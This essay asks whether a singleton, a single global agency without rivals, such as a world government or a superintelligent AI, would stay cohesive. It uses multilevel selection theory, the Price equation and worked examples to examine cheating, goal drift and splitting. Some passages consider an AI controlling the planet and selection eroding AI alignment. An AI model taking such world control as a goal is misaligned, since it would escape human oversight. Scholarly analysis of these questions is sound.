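# Would a Single Global Agent Hold Together Without Rivals?

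## What a singleton is and what holding together means

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level and nothing else is strong enough to challenge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton could be, for example, a world government or an artificial intelligence that controls the planet. It would be unusual among cooperating groups, because most groups whose members make sacrifices to work together have had rivals. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) treats it as a general finding of research on cooperation that competition between groups often drives cooperation inside them. If that is right, and rivals do much to keep groups united, it is unclear whether a group without rivals would hold together.

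### Bostrom's definition

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The single agency Bostrom describes can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from outside or inside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Other agencies count as rivals only if they are within reach. A world government would therefore not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

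His examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. Another is an "upload", a human mind that someone has copied onto a computer and then enhanced until it dominates the world. A singleton doesn't need a central institution. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values together with the people who hold them would count as one.

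The strangest case is a self-enforcing moral code that tells its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another well enough, everyone still outside has a self-interested reason to join, and the code spreads to all of them. Bostrom would call the result a singleton if the code prescribed enough to make world society as a whole act in a coordinated way. He says all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives a looser requirement, that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

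*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, uses the word more narrowly, for a single global project that would control all development of transformative AI. It lists the loss of competitive safeguards against misuse among the dangers of such a project. But a monopoly on AI development could leave governments and armies in place, and it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense only if it could override them.

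A singleton may also contain many agents with different goals. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue different ends under one set of laws. A machine singleton might only guarantee security in the background, hardly noticed by its inhabitants, or it might even deliberately increase the diversity within its domain. So "no rivals" describes only the top level, and firms, parties, regions or computer programs could still compete fiercely below it.

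This matters for one quick argument against singletons. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a preprint on the alignment of AI systems, argues that virtually every system with rigid top-down control creates pressure to challenge or redistribute that control. Even if this sweeping generalisation is true, it applies only to singletons that rule rigidly from the top, and Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must behave like a large human bureaucracy.

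### Meeting the definition today and tomorrow

The definition includes the power to prevent internal threats, so someone could argue that a singleton by definition cannot fall apart, because anything that fell apart must have lacked that power. *Paths to singleton*, an online essay on how such an agent might form, comes close to this argument when it says that "singletons are always stable". Its reason is that an established singleton would have the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent.

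That reasoning is about power at a given time. An agency that can suppress every challenger it faces this century may later lose that ability because the parts of it that do the suppressing have changed. The question, then, is whether an agent that meets the definition today will continue to meet it.

Bostrom claims only that a singleton might be perpetually stable, given good enough security technology. His earlier essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) makes stability depend on more than the absence of external competitors. The singleton must also regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise.

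The opposite objection is that no agency could ever have the power the definition demands. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a blog post, gives two examples of threats that no agency could overcome: the end of the universe and vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of altered space expands at the speed of light and destroys whatever it meets. The objection seems correct if "any threats" means literally any, but it is easily met by reading the phrase as covering only challenges from other agents, since neither example is one. A singleton destroyed in this way also would not have broken up from within, since every part of it might have been loyal until the last moment.

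### Cohesion

Cohesion is the degree to which the parts of a group act for the whole when doing so requires them to give something up. Drivers who all keep to the same side of the road are coordinated, but this is weak evidence of cohesion because each of them would want to keep to that side anyway. Paying a tax that one could safely evade is stronger evidence, because the taxpayer gives up money they could have kept.

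Cohesion comes in degrees. Biologists have found it useful to think of organisms in the same way. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* describes Queller and Strassmann's proposal that a thing is more of an organism the more its parts cooperate and the less they conflict. *Contextual organismality* adds that this unity can form or dissolve depending on ecological conditions.

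Supremacy and cohesion can exist separately. A world dictatorship might have no rivals even though its officials steal from it, and a besieged village might be very cohesive without being supreme. A singleton needs only enough cohesion to keep internal threats in check, and that amount varies with the type of singleton. A minimal machine enforcer, for example, could tolerate a good deal of selfishness among the inhabitants, provided its enforcing parts stayed reliable.

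A group can lose cohesion because its parts cheat or their goals drift apart, and it can also split into rivals. We need to treat these problems separately because evidence about one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Cheating, selection and policing

A cheater benefits from cooperation without contributing to it, whether or not it intends to. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* gives an example from bacteria. Where iron is scarce, bacterial cells release molecules called siderophores, which gather iron from the surroundings and make it available to all nearby cells. A cell that makes no siderophores saves resources and still gets iron from its neighbours' molecules. If such cells become common enough, the whole population can die out.

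Failing to contribute is also not quite enough. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, a study of a social bacterium, reserves the term for cells that exploit cooperators and gain an advantage over them by doing so. A part that fails to contribute and gains nothing by it is a loss to the group, but there is no reason to expect such parts to become more common.

Cheaters multiply through selection. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, give the minimal conditions: the members of a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. Under these conditions, the make-up of the population changes without anyone deciding that it should. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose that all the children in a school class are unusually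 good at music. They may each have had intensive training, or the school may admit only children who pass a difficult music exam. Selection works like the exam, which explains why the class contains these children and not others but doesn't make any child better at music.

Selection can work at more than one level because populations nest inside one another, as cells make up bodies and people make up societies. Darwin saw that selection at different levels may favor opposite traits. Samir Okasha recounts Darwin's reasoning about self-sacrifice in a survey chapter. A man who would die for his comrades often leaves no children, so within any tribe such men do worse than selfish ones. Yet a tribe with many such men would defeat most other tribes. The first effect is within-group selection and the second is between-group selection. The biologist Richard Dawkins called the danger from within-group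 selection "subversion from within". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, biologists in the 1960s came to see it as the main weakness of explanations that rely on between-group selection. Among humans neither process requires anyone to die, since people can also copy the customs of a successful group or move to it.

A singleton does not belong to any such population of groups. Hermida and Okasha point out that there is only one biosphere (all life on Earth), so there is no selection among biospheres. Selection does act on the organisms within it, and it tends to spread traits that benefit those organisms whatever the effect on the whole. The worry is that a singleton whose parts vary and reproduce would be in the same position. Selection would still favour parts that cheat, and there would be no competition with other groups to counter it.

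Waring and colleagues draw a pessimistic conclusion from the uniqueness of a global society, but their worry is about how its institutions would arise. They argue that humanity may never evolve the institutions it needs to manage the planet, because that would take a population of global societies and there is room for only one. Whether a global society would lose such institutions once it had them is a separate question. Bostrom even treats uniqueness as an advantage. A singleton would have no rival powers, so it could spend resources on things that do not make it stronger, such as art or play, without being selected against. Meynell and Lopez go further in *Gaia*, arguing that the Earth is an organism even though it belongs to no population of Earths and cannot evolve by natural selection. If they are right, a thing can be well integrated without any rival of its kind.

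Selection between groups is only one check on cheaters. Another is policing, which means any mechanism inside a group that stops parts from gaining at the expense of the whole, such as a tax inspectorate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, Darwin noticed something similar in tribes, where reward and punishment can leave a helpful person better off in the long run than his selfish neighbours. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could tax the kinds of agent it wanted fewer of and ban the most dangerous kinds. Policing changes which behaviour benefits the parts of a group, so it can work even when there are no other groups. But it uses resources, and the police are also parts of the group and may cheat.

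Some groups have little conflict to police. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* concludes that conflict was absent when multicellular organisms first arose, because their cells were copies of one another and had the same evolutionary interests.

### Drift

The parts of a singleton can come to have different goals even if none of them ever cheats. One common cause, which Guive Assadi describes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is that people die and their successors often disagree with them about what is valuable. For example, the founders of a world republic might write a charter promising peace and prosperity. Four generations later, officials in one region might sincerely read it as putting peace above everything, while officials in another read it as a mandate for growth. Even if all these officials worked hard, took no bribes and did their full share, their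 projects would no longer match.

An inspectorate that looks for people who fail to pay would not detect drift in goals. Preventing drift takes tools that keep goals fixed or restore them after they change. Assadi thinks that AI systems might be better placed than people to avoid drift, because they need not die and someone could reset them to an earlier state. Bostrom expects that error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly faithful, but he doubts that anyone could foresee all the effects of learning and growth. He raises the possibility of a safety pact, in which an agent authorizes trusted others to reverse changes to itself that it would not have approved beforehand.

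Goals can drift without selection, meaning they can change even if no set of goals tends to multiply. If some of the new goals happen to make their holders spread faster, selection will then make those goals more common.

### Splitting

A whole can also split into rivals. Suppose a world dictator dies and two regional commanders, each with troops and tax revenue, both claim the succession. There may be no cheaters in either half. The soldiers on both sides may be more willing than before to die for their comrades, and the commanders may share all of the old dictator's goals and disagree only about who should rule.

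A split ends a singleton immediately, because there is no longer one agency at the highest level. Cheating and drift can become severe without ending it, since a corrupt or quarrelsome world government is still the only one. A split also brings back rivals, so if competition between groups does sustain cooperation within them, the fragments could be more cohesive than the singleton was. Cheating or drift may well lead to a split, as when a province stops sending taxes to a capital that steals them, but a dispute over succession can cause one without either.

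### Stagnation

Stagnation is a different failure, in which the whole stays united but becomes less capable. Bostrom describes how a world of many states limits the damage. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, foreign technology may filter in, and the example of richer neighbours may inspire reform. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton. A world republic might, for example, fix the price of grain at a foolish level, so that the harvest shrinks every year even though farmers obey the law and pay their taxes and the provinces remain loyal.

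Avoiding one of the two failures can cause the other. Bostrom observes that preventing dangerous new kinds of agent from ever arising might require a completely static society that bans individual experiment and enhancement. A singleton that did this would protect its unity by stagnating, and might last a very long time as a result. A state with strong rivals could hardly do the same, because they would overtake it. Stagnation may eventually cause disunity as well, if the singleton becomes too incompetent to police its own parts.

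## How competition between groups sustains cooperation within them

In his argument about tribes, Darwin set selection within groups against selection between groups, but he did not settle which effect is larger. In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation that expresses both effects in the same units, so they can be added.

### The Price equation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the equation divides any change in a population's average into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from everything else. To study groups, we treat each group as a parent and its next generation as its offspring. *The Price Equation Program* then writes the change as

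Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here p is the share of cooperators in a group and p̄ is their share in the whole population. A group's fitness, w, is its number of offspring per member divided by the population average, so a group with w = 1.1 produces 10% more offspring per member than average.

Cov(w, p) measures between-group selection. It is the covariance across groups between fitness and the share of cooperators, and it is positive if groups with more cooperators produce more offspring. E(w Δp) is the average change in the share of cooperators within groups, weighted by each group's fitness. If offspring always resemble their parents, this term measures within-group selection.

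The equation follows from the definitions of its terms and assumes almost nothing about the world. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is true but uninformative. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information, and that the equation defines selection and was never meant to forecast it. The lack of assumptions is a strength when applying the equation to a singleton, because if a term is zero for any lone group, no detail of the group's biology or politics can change that.

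### Two groups, then one

Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%. A cheater has a baseline of 10 offspring, and cooperating reduces that to 9. Cooperators also produce something that benefits every member of their group, cheaters included. It gives each member extra offspring equal to 5 times the group's share of cooperators. Offspring copy their parent and stay in the parent's group.

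In the 80% group, the shared benefit is worth 4 offspring, so each cooperator has 13 and each cheater 14. The cooperators leave 1,040 offspring and the cheaters 280, which reduces the cooperators' share to 78.8%. In the 20% group, each cooperator has 10 offspring and each cheater 11, and the cooperators' share falls to 18.5%. Although the cooperators' share falls in both groups, the 80% group produces 1,320 offspring and the 20% group only 1,080. Cooperators make up 1,240 of the 2,400 offspring in total, so their overall share rises from 50% to 51.7%.

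In the equation, the rise comes from the covariance term. Members average 13.2 offspring in one group, 10.8 in the other and 12 overall, so w is 1.1 and 0.9. The share of cooperators is 0.3 above average in the fitter group and 0.3 below average in the other, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or +3.0 percentage points. The within-group term is the average of 1.1 × −1.21 and 0.9 × −1.48 points, or −1.3 points. The two terms add up to a rise of 1.7 points.

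These two groups never fight or even meet. Gardner points out that the equation has no term for competition for resources, and that selection occurs even among lineages that grow without limit, as long as they grow at different rates. So "competition between groups" can be peaceful, but it requires at least two groups that differ. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* makes this explicit by rewriting the covariance as a slope multiplied by the variance in cooperators' shares across groups. If two groups each had 50% cooperators, that variance would be zero, and rivalry between them would not favor cooperation.

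If everyone merges into one group of 200 with 50% cooperators, the shared benefit is worth 2.5 offspring. Cooperators then have 11.5 offspring and cheaters 12.5, so the cooperators' share falls to 47.9%. The between-group term is zero because a single group can't differ from the average. The loss within the group also grows, from 1.3 points to 2.1. A cheater's advantage is still one offspring, but all the variation between cooperators and cheaters is now inside one group, where selection favours cheaters. Members still average 12 offspring, so the problem doesn't show in productivity at first. As the cooperators' share keeps falling, productivity declines towards 10 offspring per member, the average in a group of only cheaters.

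A group can also reach this position by outgrowing its rival. If the two original groups keep growing separately, cooperators become more common overall for eight generations, reaching about 59%. By then the more cooperative group makes up over four-fifths of the population. After that, the cooperators' share falls every generation, because it has been falling within that group all along and there is little of the other group left to outgrow.

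Cooperators keep their advantage only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups. *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (Wilson, 2024) describes a case in water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds. Within a group, males that harass females mate more often than passive males, but harassed females feed less and lay fewer eggs. When Wilson's student Omar Eldakar let the insects move freely, females left groups with aggressive males and gathered around the passive ones. Their movements kept the groups different, which helped the passive males persist.

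### Taking away the gain from cheating

The merged group loses its cooperators because cheaters still have more offspring. Frank argues in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* (2003) that if neighbours could not compete with one another, each could do better only by making the whole group do better. If police in the example took from each cheater the one offspring that cheating gains, everyone in the merged group would have 11.5 offspring and cooperators would stay at 50%. If they took two, cooperators would rise to 52.3% without any rival group.

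The table compares the arrangements after one generation, each starting with 50% cooperators overall. The last row shows groups whose members are all the same type.

| Arrangement | Between groups (points) | Within groups (points) | Cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 80% and 20% | +3.0 | −1.3 | 51.7% |
| One merged group | 0 | −2.1 | 47.9% |
| Two groups, 80% and 20%, cheaters gain nothing | +3.9 | 0 | 53.9% |
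| One merged group, cheaters gain nothing | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Two groups, 100% and 0% | +8.3 | 0 | 58.3% |

One way organisms repress competition among their parts is to give each part a fair share in reproduction. Most animals carry their chromosomes in pairs, and meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, gives both members of a pair the same chance of getting into each egg or sperm cell. A chromosome can then leave more copies only if the whole animal has more offspring. Some chromosomes get more than their fair share, which biologists call meiotic drive, and they often carry harmful genes with them. Frank explains that genes elsewhere in the genome gain immediately by suppressing the drive, since this frees them from the harmful genes. *Repression of competition favours cooperation* (Kümmerli, van den Berg and colleagues, 2010) reports experimental support for the general principle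 in bacteria.

Growth from a single cell leaves almost no variation among the body's cells for within-group selection to act on. Copying errors still produce cells that multiply at the body's expense, such as cancer cells, but early in development many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, observes that a cancer normally has no long-term evolutionary future, because its lineage dies with the body. The exceptions are cancers that can infect others, like the facial tumour that Tasmanian devils transmit by biting. A singleton might never die and never start again from one faithful copy. A cheating lineage inside it could then persist indefinitely.

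Policing raises the further problem of who pays for it. In Frank's model, an individual's fitness is

w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

where a is how much the individual invests in policing and z is how hard it competes with its neighbours. The bars mark group averages, and c and d are the costs of policing and competing. The first factor is the vigour that remains after these costs. The second is the individual's share of the group's resources, which policing makes more equal, and the third is the success of the whole group, which unpoliced competition reduces.

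If competing carries no penalty (d = 0), policing spreads from zero when r < 1 − c, where r is the relatedness of an individual to its group. Low relatedness favors policing because close relatives already restrain themselves, whereas strangers compete so destructively that even burdensome policing is worthwhile.

But if two members of the same group compete equally hard and differ only in how much they police, their second and third factors are identical, and the one who polices less has the larger first factor. Policing therefore becomes less common inside every group, and in this model it spreads only because groups with more of it do better than other groups. In a population with only one group, members who leave policing to others do better under the same formula. Frank's related model of ostracism has the same feature, and he notes that competition between groups limits this kind of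 free-riding. So evolved policing may replace rivals for a time but still depend on them in the long run.

Some policing does not depend on the group's productivity in this way. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males, but other workers eat these eggs. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and to her sisters' sons it is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of males the queen mated with. When n exceeds 2, workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and selection favours eating the sisters' eggs even if the colony becomes no more efficient.

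Selection within a group can also preserve its customs. Wilson discusses work by Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson on groups that can settle into any of several stable states, in which members who deviate do worse than members who conform. A lone group in a good stable state would need no rivals to stay there, although competition with rivals might have spread that state in the first place. A bad state can be just as stable. Wilson compares stable states to political regimes, which may last whether they are despotic or egalitarian.

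### Williams' rule

Wilson calls the general principle Williams' rule, after the biologist George C. Williams, who argued for it in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). In its simplest form, the rule is that "group-level adaptations require a process of group-level selection". The broader version is that adaptation at any level of a hierarchy, from genes to ecosystems, requires selection at that level and tends to be undermined by selection at lower levels. Wilson calls it a rule rather than a law because he allows for occasional exceptions.

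Williams also believed that selection between groups is almost always too weak to matter. Wilson rejects that empirical claim but accepts the theoretical one. His clearest evidence comes from William Muir's experiments with hens housed in groups. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each group, he was selecting bullies, which laid more eggs by suppressing other hens' laying. After five generations the hens were plucking and killing one another, and egg production had collapsed. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive groups, production rose by 160% in five generations.

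Muir's result is strong evidence that the level of selection matters, but he chose the parents himself. Wilson's examples from nature show how hard the rule can be to apply. Beavers make ponds that may support many species, but this could be a by-product of traits that help beavers. Mites that travel on beetles are a better candidate for selection on whole communities, since a community that harms its beetle sends out fewer mites. In Wilson's study of burying beetles, the mites did their hosts no measurable harm but didn't help them either.

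The rule requires group-level selection for adaptations to arise, but a singleton could have acquired its cohesion earlier, when it still had rivals, or from a designer. The rule's claim about how cohesion is later undermined applies only if the singleton's parts vary, reproduce and gain by cheating.

### The objection from kin selection

Many biologists think it is unnecessary to speak of group selection. They explain self-sacrifice by kin selection, in which a gene for helping spreads because the helper's relatives tend to carry it too. On this view, each organism acts as if to maximize its inclusive fitness, meaning its effect on the reproduction of all its relatives, itself included, weighted by relatedness. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, cite a review by West and colleagues for the claim that group selection and kin selection are exactly equivalent descriptions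 of one process. They add that biologists have neglected the group version because it is difficult to apply to real organisms.

Wilson accepts the equivalence, and so does Turchin, a leading advocate of applying group selection to human history, in his blog post *For the Good of the Species*. W. D. Hamilton, who developed the theory of kin selection, was happy to use both descriptions. Prosocial World (2022), the organization that Wilson heads, quotes Hamilton as saying that the group version of Price's formula gave him "a far better understanding of group selection".

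If the two descriptions are equivalent, they should give the same prediction for a lone group, and the worked example confirms that they do. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rb > c. In the example, the cost c is 1 offspring and the benefit b is 5. Relatedness, r, is a statistical measure of how well an individual's own type predicts the types around it. In the two-group case, the average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average cheater in one with 32%, so r is the difference, 0.36. That makes rb 1.8, which is greater than the cost of 1, so cooperation spreads. The full calculation gives the same rise of 1.7 points.

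In the merged group, half of each individual's companions are cooperators, whether it cooperates or cheats. Its own type no longer predicts theirs, so relatedness (r) is zero and the rule favours cheating. Relatedness measures how much more similar an individual is to its companions than to the population at large, and in a lone, well-mixed group its companions are the whole population. Relatedness is therefore zero even if all the members are cousins.

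A lone group need not be well mixed. If cooperators in a world state lived mostly in certain villages and their work benefited only their own village, r would be above zero and cooperation could spread. But this is the two-group example with villages as the groups, so it would favour cooperation within villages and possibly raids between them. Wilson notes that extending cooperation to the next level up would require selection among groups of groups, but a singleton by definition has no competitors at its own level.

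The two camps still disagree about when a group counts as an adapted whole. Gardner proves that selection reliably improves the fitness of groups only if selection within them is absent, as it is in groups of clones, or where something almost completely represses competition among members. Gardner and Grafen therefore deny that policing is a group adaptation. Neither camp describes a mechanism by which selection between groups could keep a group cohesive when it is the only one.

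### Selection on a population of one

Someone might reply that a singleton still faces selection, because its environment can destroy it. A world state that can't organize its food supply, for example, may starve. Species do undergo this kind of selection without fighting one another. Turchin discusses a study of 93 fossil species of ostracods, tiny shelled crustaceans that lived between 84 and 66 million years ago. Species whose males invested most heavily in competing for mates were ten times as likely to die out as those whose males invested least. The study doesn't mention multilevel selection, but Turchin plausibly interprets the result as selection among species opposing selection within them.

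That process needed many species. With only one, extinction would have left no better-adapted species behind, and survival would have left its males as competitive as before. In Sober's music exam example, a single candidate may pass or fail, but there is nobody else whose admission could make the class more musical. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, show that the same is true of insect colonies in which only the queen reproduces. There is no selection within such colonies, and if they are all equally far from the best design, there is none between them either. A better variant that appeared in one colony could spread by displacing worse colonies, but this cannot happen if there is only one colony.

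Adaptation also needs many rounds. Suppose lasting cohesion depends on ten features of a group's constitution, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being right. A lone group then has a one-in-ten-billion chance of getting all ten right. If there are many groups and copies of the better ones replace the failures, each correct feature can be kept while the others vary. Finding all ten one after another then takes about a hundred trials. A singleton gets one trial, and if it fails, there is no more successful singleton to copy.

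A singleton's long survival would be evidence of good design, since badly designed singletons would tend to fail sooner, but surviving would not make its design good. Similarly, if many singletons existed too far apart to affect one another, the fragile ones would disappear over time and the average survivor would be sturdier, but no individual singleton would be any safer as a result.

Wilson recognizes that the Earth has no rival planets and thinks that deliberate choice can replace selection between planets. People could make the welfare of the whole planet their target, try out different practices and copy the ones that serve it best. This would provide a population of practices to select from, even with only one planet, and foresight might find good designs much faster than chance. But the people who judge the practices are also members of the group. If they began to choose practices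 that benefited themselves, there would be no better-run planet to displace them.

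## The argument that a singleton would come apart, premise by premise

Several writers conclude from the lack of rivals that a singleton could not hold together for long. Their argument has five premises:

1. A singleton has parts whose behaviour can diverge from what serves the whole.
2. Serving the whole costs the parts something.
3. In known cases, competition between wholes has kept such costly behaviour in place.
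4. A singleton has no competitor.
5. Nothing else does the same work.

The conclusion that a singleton's cohesion erodes doesn't imply that the singleton breaks up, because cohesion could level off while still high enough to suppress internal threats. *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a forum transcript of a conversation between two members of a discussion group, contains one possible reason to expect a breakup. One member expects a government without rivals to decline until it is barely competent enough to survive. It could then cope with one crisis, but two at once would eventually destroy it, though perhaps not soon. For example, if famines and epidemics each struck independently in one year out of twenty, they would coincide only about once every 400 years.

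### Parts, costs and competitors

It is easy to accept that the parts of a human institution can have different interests from the whole. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, observe that people who work face to face become loyal to one another and treat customers, other departments and distant managers as outsiders. Factory workers, for example, know which colleagues do slovenly work but cover for them and feel righteous about it.

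The premise is less secure for parts that are copies of one another. Like the cells of early multicellular organisms, such parts have the same interests as long as they cannot change independently. Palladium's essay *God Hates Singletons* (2023), which gives the fullest version of the argument for AI, argues that even shared values would not hold a singleton together. It compares a singleton's divisions to armies, intelligence agencies and industries, whose practical incentives conflict even if they agree about ultimate values. But these bodies fight over budgets partly because their members' careers depend on the outcome. Two data centres with exactly the same goal might disagree about which of them should get more electricity, but each would want it to go to whichever could use it better, so better information could settle the disagreement.

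Some of what holds a group together requires little sacrifice from its members. Heylighen and Campbell describe experiments in which groups of five people, each holding a few playing cards, had to find the best poker hand among them. The groups did best when all messages went through one central person, even if that person was the least able of the five. Groups whose members could all talk to one another drifted towards the same arrangement as they repeated the task. Following a coordinator was in everyone's interest, so this kind of unity may not depend on having rivals. Members lose out when coordinators use their position for their own benefit. Heylighen and Campbell think coordination is so valuable that a group can be better off with a coordinator who takes a great deal than with none, which gives coordinators plenty of room to exploit the group.

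The premise about known cases has a good deal of support. Waring and colleagues cite gangs of lobster fishermen, where fierce competition between gangs seems to have driven cooperation within them. But they also note that human groups often cooperate without any outside pressure. And if almost every cohesive group we know of had rivals, we can't learn from those groups what happens to a cohesive group that has none.

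A singleton has no competitors by definition, but it may still be under pressure. One participant in the *Brief Chat* suggests that hunter-gatherer bands often stayed functional because their environment was harsh, whether or not other bands threatened them. A harsh environment can't select among singletons when there is only one, but it can give the singleton's members a reason to cooperate.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the absence of competitors. *One Big Organism*, an online essay, argues that natural selection needs competing agents, so if all the dominant organisms fused into one, evolution might no longer affect them. This argument works only if the parts of the fused organism don't compete with each other either. *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023), a blog post about AI, warns that selection within a population of AI systems would favour selfish replicators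 and destroy any alignment with human purposes. It recommends an aligned singleton as the best way to keep such a population from evolving. On this view, a singleton protects against internal selection as long as it contains little variation for selection to act on.

### Three ways rivals could sustain cohesion

The claim that rivals sustain cohesion could refer to three different mechanisms. These have different requirements, and their effects should fade at very different speeds once the rivals are gone.

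**Filtering** means that groups without enough cohesion lose to others or get replaced. This is between-group selection for cohesion, so it requires several groups that differ in cohesion and pass it on. The groups' members don't need to know it is happening.

Filtering can be extremely slow. Waring and colleagues put the number of nations at about 200 and their generation time at about 250 years. At that rate, a line of states would go through only about four rounds of filtering in a thousand years. There are an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average, so Waring and colleagues expect selection to change companies much faster than states.

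When filtering stops, no member has any immediate reason to behave differently, so cohesion falls only as fast as cheating spreads. In the earlier example of a merged population that began with 50% cooperators, their share takes 24 generations to fall below 10%. That is one day for bacteria that divide every hour. For people who learn how to behave only from their parents, it is 600 years if a generation lasts 25 years. If people imitate their more successful neighbours instead, and each year brings as much change as a generation does in the example, it is 24 years.

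The past rate of filtering also suggests how quickly a world state would decay without it. If filtering kept states cohesive, they must have decayed slowly enough between rounds for most to keep working. So if a world state grew out of ordinary states and changed little else, the loss of filtering alone would probably take centuries to do serious damage.

**Threat response** means that members cooperate more when they perceive an outside danger. The sociologist William Graham Sumner stated this as a principle, and Heylighen and Campbell report that no principle of intergroup conflict was more popular among the theorists Campbell surveyed with Robert LeVine. Members respond this way only if they notice the danger, think they share it, and believe their own contribution helps. The danger need not be real, and Heylighen and Campbell complain that insecure leaders, and people who want to replace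 them, constantly manipulate such perceptions.

This effect should fade as quickly as the fear does, perhaps within months or years. Memories and habits might extend it, but probably not far beyond the lifetimes of the people who remember the danger. Heylighen and Campbell mention veterans of the Long March, the Chinese Communists' retreat in the 1930s, who had been heroically self-sacrificing but protected their sons' corruption in peacetime. The end of the threats would not affect parts that never responded to them, such as a computer program that does its share of the work whether or not an enemy exists.

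**Discipline of leaders** means that leaders limit exploitation and waste because a rival could take advantage of their weakness. The rival must be near and strong enough to do this, and the leaders must expect to suffer personally if it does. Heylighen and Campbell apply the idea to industry, where they think competition between whole factories would help curb abuses by managers.

A leader who understands that the last rival has gone could begin to steal the same day. In practice, courts, auditors and the leader's own habits would slow this down, so the restraint that rivals impose might take a few changes of leadership, or several decades, to wear off. But that restraint may not have been very strong in the first place. The Soviet Union faced a powerful rival throughout the Cold War, yet its officials had special shops that sold subsidized Western goods, and their children had privileged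 access to universities. According to Heylighen and Campbell, ordinary workers knew about these privileges and became cynical.

A commenter on the *Brief Chat* makes a similar point about the United States. The commenter thinks internal politics keeps its government stable, and that the government does not seem to avoid corruption out of fear that another country will outcompete it. The participant who replied expects that an isolated United States would eventually dissolve, because each state would have less reason to take part in the federal government and more reason to grab a larger share for itself. Unlike the discipline of leaders, this mechanism depends on what the states gain by staying together, so it would operate even if every federal official were honest.

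The different speeds help in interpreting evidence. If a group's cohesion collapses within five years of its last rival's defeat, filtering is a poor explanation, because cheaters have had little time to spread by inheritance. If cohesion survives for a century, threat response probably didn't sustain it, unless someone kept the group's members afraid.

### Arising through competition and needing it to persist

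The argument requires that cohesion needs competition to persist, but much of the evidence shows only that cohesion arose through competition. The stable customs that Wilson discusses, for example, may have spread through competition between groups and yet need no rivals to persist.

A custom can outlast the competition that spread it if people copy the majority. Heylighen and Campbell discuss a model by Boyd and Richerson in which copying the majority is often a learner's best strategy, because the majority tends to be right about useful things. Copying the majority also makes people within a group alike and exaggerates small differences between groups, so groups with helpful customs can replace others.

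Suppose that a custom of sharing food has spread in this way until 90% of people follow it, and then all the rival groups disappear. Each newcomer asks three people at random and copies whatever most of them do. If p is the share of people who follow the custom, the chance that a newcomer adopts it is

3p² − 2p³

which is 97.2% when p is 90%. Now suppose that one in twenty of these newcomers later stops sharing because it pays to keep the food. The custom does not decay. It settles at 94% and stays there, with no rival group and no police.

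The custom would still disappear if a disaster reduced the sharers to less than about 56%, because copying would then start to work against them. It would also disappear if more than one in nine newcomers gave it up in each generation, however common it had been at the start. Heylighen and Campbell doubt that copying is strong enough to keep a large society uniform, because beliefs change as they pass from person to person. They add that writing and computer files preserve a message much better.

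Insect colonies are an example on the other side. Heylighen and Campbell think that competition between nests first produced the division of labour among workers and soldiers, and that this competition is still necessary. Coordination in a nest depends on about a dozen chemical signals, which the insects release and respond to automatically. Mutations continually disturb these responses, and nests whose responses no longer fit together survive less often. Without this selection, the disturbances would accumulate, even in a colony whose workers were all sterile and so could not gain by cheating. Heylighen and Campbell likewise think that bodies need selection among whole organisms to keep the signals between their cells in order.

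The two cases differ in whether anyone inside the group corrects deviations and benefits from doing so. A learner who copies the majority is only trying to learn something useful, but upholds the custom as a side effect. No insect benefits from repairing a faulty signal in its own genes, and none would know how. So for the argument to work, rivals must have created the singleton's cohesion, and that cohesion must be more like the insects' signals than like the custom of sharing food.

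### Published arguments and informal ones

The academic work is mostly about whether a cohesive global society could arise, while the claim that an existing singleton would break up comes mainly from essays and forum discussions. Heylighen and Campbell were responding to the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, who had predicted that nations would inevitably unite under a world government. They call any level at which whole systems survive or fail a "node of selection". City-states and nations plausibly form such nodes, but Heylighen and Campbell doubted the prediction because they could find no obvious node at the level of the whole world.

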